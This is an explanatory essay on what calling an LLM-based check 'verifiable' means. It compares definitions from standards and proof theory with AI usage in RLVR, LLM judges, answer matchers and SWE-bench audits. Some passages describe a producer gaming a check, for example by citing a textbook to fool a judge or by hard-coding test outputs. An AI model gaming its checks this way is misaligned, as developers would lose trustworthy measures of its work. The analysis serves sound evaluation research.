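# When may an LLM-based check be called verifiable?

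## What a check is and what it means to verify

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. People use LLMs to answer questions, write software and mathematical proofs, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer. Because LLMs produce more than anyone can read, developers check much of the output automatically. They can run a test suite on a program, run a proof checker on a proof, or compare an exam answer with a known one. They can also ask an LLM for a verdict. Both kinds of check are often called verification. Engineers, measurement scientists and theorists of proof defined that word in different ways long before LLMs were used for checking, so a check can meet one definition but not another.

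### One answer, two checks

A model is asked "What is 1 divided by 8, to two decimal places?" and answers "0.13". A teacher with a thousand such answers to check might write a matcher, a few lines of code that compare each answer, character by character, with a reference answer that someone accepted as correct in advance. The reference answer here is also "0.13", so the matcher returns a pass. The teacher might instead send the question and the answer to a second language model, ask "Is this correct?", and count "yes" as a pass. A language model used this way is called a judge. The matcher is an executed check, which means its verdict comes from running fixed code.

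A check takes an item and a requirement and returns a verdict. The item is the output under examination, here "0.13", and the requirement is the statement of what the item must satisfy. The check also has evidence, which is everything it draws on, and a decision procedure, which turns the evidence into a pass or a fail (or, with some judges, a score).

The matcher and the judge received the same item, but even if they returned the same verdict, their evidence and decision procedures have little in common. The matcher's evidence is two four-character strings, and its decision procedure is a comparison that anyone could redo by hand. The judge's evidence is the question, the answer, the instruction and whatever the model has retained from its training. Its decision procedure is a long computation that produces probabilities for the next word. The software commonly draws a word at random from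 those probabilities, so a second run can turn a "yes" into a "no".

The matcher and the judge also differ in what they require of an answer. One eighth is exactly 0.125, halfway between 0.12 and 0.13. Schools usually teach pupils to round a half up, which gives 0.13. Python and some other programming languages round a half to the nearest even digit, which gives 0.12. Whoever wrote the reference answer chose one of these rules, and the matcher enforces it implicitly. The instruction "Is this correct?" doesn't specify a rule, so a judge could reasonably accept only 0.13, accept both 0.12 and 0.13, or reject both because the exact value is 0.125.

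A check gives a false pass when it accepts an item that does not meet the requirement, and a false fail when it rejects one that does. The matcher gives a false fail when a model writes ".13", because the teacher cared about the number but the code compares characters. It gives a false pass when the reference answer contains a mistake and the model makes the same one. Both terms only make sense if the requirement is separate from the decision procedure. If a developer defines "correct" as "whatever the judge accepts", the judge cannot be wrong, and the developer learns nothing from a pass.

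### A requirement that someone can check

Customers and suppliers of software have to agree on what a program must do before anyone writes it. In its recommended practice 830 on software requirements, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, 1998) calls a requirement verifiable if and only if there exists "some finite cost-effective process with which a person or machine can check" that the product meets it. Ambiguous requirements, such as "works well", "good human interface" and "shall usually happen", are in general not verifiable. IEEE's example of a verifiable requirement is that the program must produce its output within 20 seconds of a certain event on 60% of occasions, and within 30 seconds on all of them. An author can often repair a vague requirement by adding similar details. For example, a requirement that a typist can perform some function should state the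 typist's grade, the length of the training and the minutes allowed. If nobody can devise a way to check a requirement, the author should remove or revise it.

"Verifiable" here describes the requirement, not the check. Any finite and affordable process will do, including a person reading the output and forming an opinion, so the definition doesn't exclude a language model. It also doesn't limit how often the process may err. The 30-second rule covers every time the program will ever run, so no finite series of timed runs can confirm it. IEEE still counts the rule as verifiable because its terms are concrete and its quantities measurable. It counts "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" as nonverifiable, on the ground that testing for it is theoretically impossible. One slow run refutes the time limit, whereas no finite run, watched from outside, shows that a program will never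 stop, but a finite test can't confirm either requirement. A requirement can therefore be verifiable in this sense even if every affordable check of it misses some failures.

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018) is the second edition of international standard 29148, which replaced IEEE's practice in 2011. It describes a requirement as an expression of needs "in a very specific, precise and unambiguous manner", and it separates requirements verification, which confirms that the requirement is well formed, from requirements validation, which confirms that it defines the system that the people concerned intended. "Is this correct?" might fail verification because it leaves the rounding rule open. "Does the answer equal one eighth to two decimal places, with halves going up?" would pass, and a teacher can put that question to a judge as easily as to a matcher. Making the requirement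 precise takes only one added clause for a sum, but doing the same for "the answer is helpful" may lose most of what the author meant.

### Objective evidence, and the difference between verification and validation

In measurement science, verification concerns an item and the evidence about it. JCGM's *verification*, an entry in the standard dictionary of measurement, the International Vocabulary of Metrology, defines the term as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) maintains that dictionary. The quality-management standard ISO 9000 uses nearly the same words. Electropedia's *verification* (2015), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, takes its definition from the 2005 edition of ISO 9000, "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence, that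 specified requirements have been fulfilled". (The current edition is ISO's *Quality management* (2026).) IUPAC's *verification*, a 2021 recommendation for chemists, gives both the ISO and JCGM definitions.

*Objective evidence*, a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), reproduces the term's definition from the 2015 edition of ISO 9000: data "supporting the existence or verity of something", which people may obtain by observation, measurement, test or other means. In an audit, objective evidence generally consists of records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. IUPAC also accepts alternative calculations and document review.

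Someone who regards judges as verifiers can argue that this definition is broad enough to include them, since a judge reviews a document, its "yes" is a piece of data, and the definition permits "other means". A sceptic can answer from the same texts that a "yes" supports the claim that 0.13 is right only to the extent that the judge says "yes" less often to wrong answers, and a bare "yes" doesn't show how often it does that. A note to JCGM's definition says that measurement uncertainty should be considered where applicable. Suppose a metal pin may be at most 10.0 mm long, and a gauge that can be off by 0.2 mm reads 9.9 mm. The pin could still be too long. On this view a judge's verdict is a reading from an instrument, and it becomes evidence once somebody has established how far off the instrument can be. The sceptic's argument is stronger, but it excludes only judges whose errors nobody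 has measured. A judge that writes out the division of 1 by 8 provides better evidence, because a reader can redo the calculation instead of relying on the judge's word.

Verification in this sense is relative to a specified requirement, which may be the wrong one. Metrologists use a separate term, *validation*, which JCGM defines as "verification, where the specified requirements are adequate for an intended use". For example, a procedure ordinarily used to measure nitrogen in water may need validation for human serum. IUPAC's definition of validation, written for chemists, also refers to the requirements for a specific intended use, and allows the conditions of use to be real or simulated. The glossary of the Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK) describes verification as "The system was built right" and validation as "The right system was built".

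An answer can meet its stated requirement and still be unfit for its purpose. If the requirement is two decimal places, "0.13" meets it, but a pharmacist who needs one eighth of a milligram and reads 0.13 has a verified answer and a dose that is 4% too high. The gap can be wider with programs. If the specification of a sorting program demands only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass a perfect check. Improving the check doesn't help, because the fault is in the requirement, and this is true for both executed checks and judges. A judge may even have an advantage, because a model that applies common sense to the specification might flag that an empty list is not what anyone wanted, though it would then be performing validation against an unwritten requirement.

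### Soundness and completeness

Theorists of proof apply the word to a procedure. In their usage a verifier is an algorithm that decides whether to accept a claim, and its designer has to state how it can fail. (AI researchers use "verifier" more loosely, often for any component that returns a verdict on correctness.) Write x for the requirement, y for the item, and accept(x, y) for the verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The check is sound if, for every x and y,

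accept(x, y) = 1 implies that y is acceptable for x.

It is complete if the converse holds for every x and y:

y is acceptable for x implies that accept(x, y) = 1.

A sound check gives no false passes, and a complete check gives no false fails. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a check that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

Working systems often have one property without the other. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to write Rust programs together with proofs that they meet a formal specification, and uses a tool called Verus to check the proofs mechanically. The verifier is written as a function v(x, y) that returns 0 or 1, and the method relies on its soundness: if Verus accepts a program, the program meets its specification for all permitted inputs, which no set of unit tests can guarantee.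 Verus is not complete, however, so it can reject a correct program. The paper therefore trains the model only on programs that pass, and avoids methods that could penalise it for correct programs that Verus rejects. With this approach, a false fail loses a training example, while a false pass would teach the model something wrong.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced verifiers that may err with a small probability, in the theory of interactive proofs. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, summarise the arrangement: a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier interrogates it before deciding whether to accept. With error levels δ (delta) for false passes and γ (gamma) for false fails, the two properties become

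Pr[accept(x, y) = 1] ≤ δ for every y that is not acceptable for x,

Pr[accept(x, y) = 1] ≥ 1 − γ for every y that is acceptable for x.

In the interactive case, the prover also sends messages. The bound on false passes must hold for any prover strategy, while the bound on false fails applies only when the prover answers honestly.

Rūsiņš Freivalds's check of matrix multiplication shows how to prove such a bound. Suppose somebody claims that C is the product of two n × n tables of numbers, A and B. Redoing the multiplication by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. The verifier instead picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about n² steps. If C is right, the two results always agree, so γ is zero. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a nonzero entry. Switching the corresponding entry of r between 0 and 1 changes the result for that row, so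 at most one of the two settings can hide the error, and the check passes a wrong C with probability at most one half. Five independent rounds lower the bound to 1/32, about 3%, and twenty lower it to less than one in a million.

A check can have a known error bound and still be weak. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference organiser who tests a schedule by picking one of its J requirements at random. If the schedule contains a conflict, the test exposes it with probability at least 1/J, which is 2% for fifty requirements. More rounds reduce the chance of a false pass, but when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes, they also weaken the guarantee that a true claim will pass. If the prover answers adequately and the person carries out each round correctly with probability 0.98, a true claim survives five rounds with probability at least 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Zhang and colleagues derive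 bounds on both kinds of error for human reviewers, but each application must supply the error limits for a single round, since the theorems do not provide them for any particular person or model.

The words "for every y" matter because they make the probability in the definition hold for each item separately. That probability comes from the verifier's own random choices. A trial on a sample instead measures the share of the sample's wrong items that the check passed. Suppose a judge passes two out of a hundred wrong answers, and those two are the only ones that cite a textbook. The measured rate is 2%, but a producer that learns to cite a textbook may get past the judge every time. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model-based checker with a good average can still fail systematically on some claims. Their protocol therefore allows such a checker only if there is a limit on its false-pass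 rate that no prover can exceed, whatever it tries. They also ran simulations with a second LLM as the verifier, and in two stress tests it rejected most of the deliberately wrong defences. That measurement is encouraging, but it does not bound the chance that the verifier will pass a defence the prover has yet to try.

### Six things the word can promise

Someone who describes a check as verifiable, or its result as verified, may be promising any of the following.

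- The requirement is clear enough to decide. This is IEEE's condition, and the other two traditions presuppose it when they speak of "specified requirements" or of claims that are either true or false.
- The check is repeatable: the same check on the same input gives the same verdict again. Mechanical proof checking has this property, and in measurement the scatter of repeated readings forms part of the uncertainty.
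- The verdict depends only on the item and the requirement. The notation accept(x, y) expresses this, since the function has no third argument for the phrasing of an instruction or the place of an answer in a list.
- The error rates are known, for false passes and for false fails.
- These error rates hold when the producer adapts to the check.
- There is a record that a third party can check, as auditors expect of objective evidence.

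| Property | Requirements engineering | Metrology and quality management | Proof theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement clear enough to decide | Yes | Yes | Yes, as an assumption |
| Repeatability | No | Only as part of measurement uncertainty | Only as a consequence of small errors |
| Verdict depends only on item and requirement | No | In part, through "objective" | Yes, apart from the verifier's random choices |
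| Known error rates | No | Where measurement uncertainty applies | Yes |
| Error rates that hold when the producer adapts | No | No | Yes |
| Record that a third party can check | No | Yes, in audits | Only if the proof is a fixed text |

None of the three definitions includes all six. Metrologists had little reason to ask for error rates that still hold after the measured object adapts, because a reference material does not change its composition in anticipation of being measured. A language model in training changes in response to the check, so the proof theorists' assumption of a hostile prover fits it better than the metrologists' assumption of an object that does not react.

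The properties are also only loosely linked. A matcher with a wrong reference answer is perfectly repeatable, but it makes the same mistake on every run. A judge can return the same verdict on every run of one prompt and a different verdict when somebody rephrases the instruction, so its verdict depends on more than the item and the requirement. However, a low error probability on every item does make a check nearly repeatable. If a check passes a wrong item with probability at most δ, and δ is below one half, then two independent runs on that item disagree with probability at most 2δ(1 − δ), which is just under 2% for δ = 0.01. The same bound holds for acceptable items, with γ in place of δ.

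Proof theory supplies the third-party record less reliably than the other properties. A Verus proof is a text, and anyone with the tool can rerun the check. The transcript of an interactive proof is weaker evidence for an outsider. In the matrix example, someone who knows the random column r in advance can construct a wrong C that passes, so a reader of the transcript has to trust that the verifier chose r at random and only after the prover had committed to C. The verifier knows this firsthand, but a later auditor can know it only if someone kept a trustworthy record of how and when r was chosen.

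## How AI researchers use "verifiable", "verifier" and "judge"

AI researchers rarely say which of the six properties they have in mind when they call something verifiable. They disagree mainly about what may return the verdict. Some papers allow only a program, others also allow a language model if it compares the item with a reference answer, and a few allow any model that assesses correctness. All these uses are current, so a reader can't tell from the word "verifier" alone whether a judge was involved.

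### What a program can check

IFEval, a benchmark of how well LLMs follow instructions, explicitly restricts "verifiable" to what a program can check. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid relying on human graders, who are slow and inconsistent, or on a judge, whose correctness nobody guarantees. They therefore used only verifiable instructions, which they define as those where "a simple, interpretable, and deterministic program" can decide whether a response follows them. They found 25 types, including "write 450 to 500 words" and a ban on commas, and wrote 541 prompts that contain them. "Write with a funny tone" does not qualify, because the standard is unclear.

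One prompt in the benchmark asks for a funny, memorable name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request before answering. A program can check the repetition, but nothing in the benchmark checks whether the name is funny, so a pass covers only part of what the user asked for.

Zhou and colleagues also concede that very few instructions are completely verifiable by their own standard. If an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting symbols make a plain text comparison fail. To reduce such false fails, they added a loose score, which passes a response if any of eight versions of it complies (for example, one without bold markers or without the first line). GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts on the strict score and 79.3% on the loose one. The loose score can also introduce false passes, because deleting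 the first line may bring an overlong response under its word limit. The two scores don't show how much of the 2.4-point difference comes from these false passes.

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, carried this use into training and introduced the label reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a number called a reward for each, and changes so that highly rewarded outputs become more likely. Developers commonly took the reward from a second model that had learned to predict human preferences. RLVR replaces this reward model with a verification function:

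v(x, y) = α if y is correct for x, and 0 otherwise.

The team set α to 10 and subtracted a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. For school mathematics problems, the code extracts the last number in the response and compares it with a stored answer. For IFEval-style instructions, each template has its own checking function. The training set had roughly 30,000 prompts, and the team left "more complex verifiers" to future work. Adding a reward model's score to the verifiable reward gave noisier results than the verifiable reward alone.

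The formula refers to correctness, but the code checks whether a response matches a stored answer or satisfies a constraint. These are the same only if the check is sound and complete. *Tulu 3* also describes v as a deterministic function, which rules out a judge that samples its verdict at random, but not one that always returns the most probable verdict and runs identically each time. IFEval's definition excludes that judge too, because a language model is not a simple and interpretable program.

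Recent papers still reserve "verifiable" for rule-based or programmatic checks. *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning methods, describes RLVR as using "a rule-based or programmatic verifier". *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) contrasts programmatic checks with LLM judgments.

### Tasks that researchers call non-verifiable

If only programs can verify, any task that needs a judge is non-verifiable. *PentestJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2025) uses that word in a heading, "LLM Judges for Non-Verifiable Tasks". The paper grades AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a computer network to find its weaknesses. A program can often confirm that an agent reached its target, but it is harder to write one that decides whether the agent worked discreetly and thoroughly. Human experts therefore broke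 those qualities down into a tree of yes-or-no questions. A judge answers each question by searching the record of the agent's actions, which averages 138 tool calls.

Some of these criteria may not need a judge. For example, one is that the agent refrains from interacting with a particular named machine, and searching the record for that machine's name and address would probably settle most cases. Another criterion, that the agent "did not create new processes when avoidable", does require judgement about what was avoidable. But Caldwell and colleagues report that similarly skilled human graders never disagreed about the same record. They don't say how many gradings they compared, but if the agreement is real, the criteria meet IEEE's condition, because a person can decide them in finite time. In that case, "non-verifiable" means only that nobody has written a program for the task. The paper's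 usage is also inconsistent, since it describes LLM judges as "verifying" qualities of the agent's process.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, put judged and program-checked tasks into one formula. A rubric has k criteria with weights w_j, and c_j(x, y) is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it does not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r(x, y) = Σ w_j c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j.

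RLVR is the special case with a single criterion of weight 1, where c_1 is an exact match or a test run. In the general case, a language model judge supplies the values of c_j. This change from code to a language model matters more than the change in the number of criteria, but the formula doesn't show it. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. That rating doesn't show which criteria the response met.

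Gunjal and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "beyond verifiable domains" in their paper's subtitle, and in the conference version they describe their method as extending RLVR beyond such domains. Taken literally, this would mean training with verifiable rewards where no rewards are verifiable. The description makes sense if "RLVR" has become the name of a training method and a "verifiable domain" is a subject, such as mathematics, where most questions have one known answer.

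### A judge with a reference answer

Many exam questions have a known answer that a model can express in dozens of ways, and a matcher will reject some of them, as it rejected ".13". In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to compare responses with the known answer, and they call these models verifiers. The paper divides judging into two kinds. In objective judgement, the judge decides whether a response is correct by comparing it with a reference answer. In subjective judgement, there is usually no reference answer, and the judge scores a response or chooses between two on grounds such as usefulness or creativity.

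The names are somewhat misleading, because Liu and colleagues also count finding errors in the steps of a solution as subjective judgement, although a step in a calculation is right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. The division depends on whether the judge has a reference answer. A judge that has one only needs to check whether two answers agree, which is usually easier than solving the problem.

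Liu and colleagues obtained clear requirements partly by choosing their items. They collected more than 1.3 million responses from over 50 models and discarded as too easy those on which three small language models gave the same verdict. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then judged the remaining responses under several different prompts. Responses that received consistent verdicts became training data, and people labelled the rest, mostly for a test set. Liu and colleagues removed proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with an unclear tolerance from the test set. A question asking for one eighth to two decimal places, with no rounding rule, might well have been removed for unclear tolerance.

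Even with a reference answer, the judge has to interpret the question. If a pupil must simplify 2x + 3x and the reference answer is 5x, the response "2x + 3x" is wrong even though it equals 5x. When a reference answer lists several acceptable answers, a response that gives one of them may be enough. Liu and colleagues found that LLM judges made mistakes in both kinds of case. They also couldn't find one prompt that worked for every set of questions, and had to write prompts in Chinese for a Chinese set. The verdict therefore depended on the prompt as well as on the item and the requirement.

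Other researchers apply the RLVR label to training with such judges. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) extends RLVR to subjects with free-form reference answers and uses the confidence of a reference-based judge as the reward. According to the paper, the mathematics sets in earlier RLVR work typically had reference answers of less than two words. Experts wrote some of the free-form answers, but others came from text used to train language models, and LLMs generated the rest. A pass against an LLM's answer shows that two models agree, which is weaker evidence than agreement with an answer that an expert has accepted.

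*RLPR* (2025) keeps the reference answer and removes the judge. Its reward is the probability that a model would produce the reference answer, so nothing separately judges whether the response is right. The subtitle describes this as taking RLVR to general domains "without verifiers". In this usage, a reward can count as verifiable even if no part of the system verifies anything.

### Any model that assesses correctness

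*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "verifier" for a model that has no reference answer. By the paper's definitions, a judge forms an overall opinion and assigns a decision, whereas a verifier "confirms the truth or correctness of something and requires more detailed evaluations". In practice, the two differ in how they compute a score.

Their model reads a task and the records of two agents that attempted it, and scores each record on a scale of up to 20 levels. A standard judge returns only its most probable score. Kwok and colleagues take the probabilities of all the scores and compute the expected value, then average over C criteria and K repeated evaluations:

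R(x, y) = (1 / CK) Σ_c Σ_k Σ_g p(v_g | x, c, y) φ(v_g).

Here x is the task, y is the record, v_g is one of G score symbols, p is the probability the model assigns to that symbol under criterion c, and φ converts the symbol to a number. Suppose that on a five-level scale the model assigns one record a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another record a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4. A standard judge scores both as 5, but their expected values are 4.6 and 4.9, so the second record ranks higher when expected values are used.

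Kwok and colleagues tested the method on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. They paired a successful attempt at each task with a failed one and counted how often the successful attempt got the higher score. This pairwise accuracy rose from 73.1% with one score symbol to 77.5% with twenty. Repeating the scoring sixteen times instead of once raised it from 74.7% to about 77.5%. Using one of three criteria alone gave between 75.2% and 76.4%, and averaging all three gave 78.3%.

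These gains don't justify the change of name. Twenty levels make the output more detailed, but the model doesn't examine the record any more closely. Kwok and colleagues themselves note that a larger set of scores gives the model no new information, and that repeated scoring reduces random variation but not bias. Separate criteria fit their definition better, since the model has to answer several narrower questions. But Caldwell and colleagues divide their task much more finely in *PentestJudge* and still call the result a judge.

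The effect of finer scores is easiest to see in one pair of runs that Kwok and colleagues scored 100 times. The agents had to rewrite a slow database query to run faster without changing its results. One agent waited for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other never made that comparison on the real database, and failed.

| Scoring method | Correct run higher | Tie | Failed run higher |
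|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, five levels ("judge") | 12 | 88 | 0 |
| Expected value, five levels ("verifier") | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected value, twenty levels ("verifier") | 77 | 0 | 23 |

The expected value is clearly better for choosing between the runs. It picks the correct run 77 times in 100, compared with about 56 for the judge when ties are broken by a coin toss. The comparison looks different for confirming that a run is correct, because the judge's scores favoured the correct run whenever they differed, while the twenty-level "verifier" favoured the failed run 23 times. One pair of runs can't establish an error rate for either method, but it shows that removing ties can produce wrong verdicts as well as right ones.

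A higher score also doesn't show whether either record is acceptable, because if both agents failed, one of them will still usually score higher. To turn the score into a pass or a fail, somebody would have to choose a threshold and measure its false passes and false fails. Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure those errors. The method is still useful for choosing among attempts. When GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task, choosing an attempt by score raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised it to 92.1%.

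The standard judge was already a verifier in the loose sense common in AI papers, and Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that such judges "can be used as verifiers". Proof theorists would not call either method a verifier, because neither has a bound on false passes.

Software can adopt the wide use in a function's name. NVIDIA's *LLM-as-Judge Verification*, a tutorial for the NeMo Gym training software, explains that the software calls a function named verify() after a model finishes a task, and that this function returns the reward. Developers can put either a matcher or a call to a judge inside it. In the tutorial's example, a judge reads a harmless request and the model's response, then ends its reply with a label for "complied" or "refused". The code uses the first of these labels that appears in the reply. The reward is 1 for compliance, 0 for refusal, and 0.5 if the reply contains neither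 label. A failed connection to the judge can also produce a 0.5, which the training process treats as a reward.

The training process receives only a number from verify(), whether code or a judge produced it. NVIDIA recommends a deterministic verifier for exact matches, multiple-choice questions and executable tests, because it is faster, cheaper and more stable. It recommends a judge for rubrics and equivalence of meaning, but warns that judges can be non-deterministic and can favour text because of its position.

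### What to report when a judge is unavoidable

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, define RLVR as training on "automatically checkable" signals rather than on models of human preference. That phrase alone could include a judge, since a judge is automatic, but their examples are unit tests, exact matches and checks of citations against retrieved text. Elsewhere they contrast judges with "programmatic verifiers" and say researchers should prefer such verifiers wherever they exist.

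Their reason is that small changes to a judge's set-up can move results by as much as the improvements that papers report. Such changes include using a different random seed, moving the instruction, reordering the options, or changing how the software divides the computation between processors. However, safety refusals and the quality of long texts often have only a partial programmatic check, or none. For these, Tu and colleagues ask researchers to vary the prompt and format, test the judge with adversarial inputs, report how much the scores move, document how far different judges agree, and release all templates and settings. At a minimum, they require one stress test, in which the judge scores the same outputs under several prompt templates or instruction orders and the researchers publish the spread of scores.

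The spread in verdicts shows how much they depend on something other than the item and the requirement. The released settings are part of the record that a third party needs. Neither gives an error rate, because a judge can be consistently wrong and several judges can make the same mistake. Adversarial probes can expose false passes directly, but only the kinds that someone thought to test.

### Claims that evidence can support, and citations that a reader can follow

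Two further senses concern statements made to people. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) uses "verifiable claims" for statements about AI systems and their development that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely to be true. For example, a company might claim that it removed private data before training a model, and an outside auditor might examine its records. This sense is close to the idea of objective evidence in quality management. The thing being verified is a developer's claim, and verifying it may take weeks of human work.

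People also call an answer verifiable when its statements carry citations that a reader can follow. The reader can use these to check the answer, but someone may not have done so yet. A citation may lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence citing it. A program can confirm that the page exists and contains a quoted phrase, but it usually takes a person or a judge to decide whether the page supports a paraphrase. The same answer can therefore be verifiable in this sense and non-verifiable in the sense that IFEval introduced.

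The table lists which of the six properties each use requires. An individual check may have more of them than its name demands.

| Property | A program can check it | A judge compares it with a reference answer | Any model assesses it | Evidence can support the claim | A reader can follow the citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement clear enough to decide | Yes | Mostly, through the reference answer | No | Yes | No |
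| Repeatability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Verdict depends only on item and requirement | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Known error rates | No | No | No | No | No |
| Error rates that hold when the producer adapts | No | No | No | No | No |
| Record that a third party can check | Only if the code and items are available | No | No | Yes | Yes, the cited source |

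## Executed checks: what a pass establishes and where it fails

When researchers reserve "verifiable" for what a program can check, anyone with the code and the items can reproduce the verdicts, but this does not limit how often the verdicts are wrong. An executed check can pass a wrong output or fail a correct one, and its likely errors depend on what it runs. Most executed checks of AI output are answer matchers, test suites or formal verifiers.

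### Answer matchers

An answer matcher usually has to extract the final answer from a model's response before comparing it with the reference answer. If the reference answer is "1/2" and the model writes "0.5", a character-by-character comparison gives a false fail, because the numbers are equal.

Better matchers compare values. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *Hybrid Reinforcement*. The code parses the answer into a structured form, such as a number or an algebraic expression, simplifies it, and tests whether it is equivalent to the reference. Such a matcher accepts "0.5" for "1/2", but it would also wrongly pass a pupil who was asked to simplify 2x + 3x and returned it unchanged instead of writing 5x.

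Tao and colleagues tested three rule-based matchers on hard cases. Two come with verl, an open-source reinforcement learning package, and the third is the Math-Verify library. Three language models each answered 250 mathematics problems, half chosen because their complicated answer formats tend to cause false fails. The published percentages correspond to 386 correct and 364 wrong responses, and the counts below are based on those totals.

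| Matcher | Correct responses accepted (of 386) | Wrong responses accepted (of 364) | False-fail rate | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math_reward (verl) | 39 | 1 | 89.9% | 0.3% |
| math_verify (verl) | 264 | 0 | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Math-Verify library | 149 | 6 | 61.4% | 1.6% |

All three matchers are deterministic and received the same 750 responses, yet they accepted 40, 264 and 155 of them. Nearly all the errors are false fails. For example, the Math-Verify library handles many differences in formatting and units, but it can reject a correct answer when the response gives a list and the reference gives a set. False fails are probably much rarer on ordinary problems, since Tao and colleagues chose hard ones. The table shows no false passes for verl's math_verify, but this doesn't prove that it is sound. A matcher that accepted 0.8% of incorrect answers like these would still show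 no false passes in about one in twenty samples of this size.

A pass establishes that the final answer agrees with the reference answer under the matcher's rule. It does not show whether the reference answer is right or how the model reached its own answer. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one uncovered square. The answer is 2112, and a matcher would pass a response containing only that number. A full solution must describe an arrangement of 2112 tiles and prove that fewer tiles cannot work.

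*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 olympiad problems. For 50 of them, the model must also write out a concrete object, such as a tiling or a colouring, which a short Python program checks. If rectangular tiles must cover a 25 × 25 grid except for one square in each row and column, the known formula n + 2√n − 3 gives a minimum of 32 tiles. Code can confirm that 32 proposed rectangles don't overlap and that they leave one square uncovered in each row and column. That would prove that 32 tiles are enough, but not that 31 are too few. In *ComBench*, a judge assesses the written proof.

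These Python programs can also contain mistakes. *ComBench* therefore runs every program on a reference object that it must accept. A program that rejects everything fails this test, but one that accepts everything passes, so people also inspect whether the code enforces the mathematical constraints or only the format.

### Test suites

A test suite checks a program by running it. Each test supplies an input and states what should happen, typically by giving the expected output, and the suite passes the program if every test succeeds. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the largest element of a list of whole numbers, and it submits this:

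```
def largest(numbers):
    best = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

The developer's tests use the lists [3, 1, 2], [7] and [4, 9, 9, 5]. The function correctly returns 3, 7 and 9, so the suite returns a pass. On the list [−4, −2, −9], however, `best` starts at 0 and no element exceeds it, so the function returns 0, which isn't in the list. The correct answer is −2, so the suite gave a false pass.

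The developer can add the negative list to the suite so that it rejects this function. The suite is still unsound, because for almost any finite set of tests somebody could write a program that stores the expected outputs and returns nonsense for every other input. In an example from Wilf and colleagues, the only test of a prime-number checker is that it returns "true" for 3, so the program `return n == 3` passes.

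A suite can be sound if the possible inputs are few enough to try them all. A function of one 32-bit integer has about 4.3 billion inputs, which a computer can feasibly try. A list of five such integers has more than 10⁴⁸ possible values, which is too many to try. For most programs, a pass establishes only that the program behaved as expected on the tested inputs, in the software environment where it ran. A pass can still be good evidence that the program is correct if the tests would have exposed the mistakes the programmer was likely to make. Tests with negative numbers, repeated values and one-element lists would expose most of the likely mistakes in `largest`.

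### What audits of coding benchmarks found

Real test suites also produce false fails, and two audits in 2026 showed how common their faults can be. Both examined benchmarks derived from SWE-bench, which tests models on real software repairs. Each SWE-bench problem comes from an issue report that the developers of an open-source Python project have already resolved. The model sees the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write its own repair. Hidden tests then check that the issue is fixed and that the rest of the software still works. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified.

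Many of the 500 problems still had faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found material faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair need not share. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's summary says that the tests in all 82 problems reject correct solutions, but its fuller account describes faults in "test design and/or problem description", so the tests may not be to blame in every case.

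One problem came from pylint, a tool that inspects Python code. The issue report is a request for type information in the diagrams that pylint generates. The project's developers wrote a new function for this, `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests examine any diagram. Another problem came from the mathematics package sympy, whose developers resolved three issues with one change. The tests cover all three issues, but the description given to the model covers only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue and failed on the other two.

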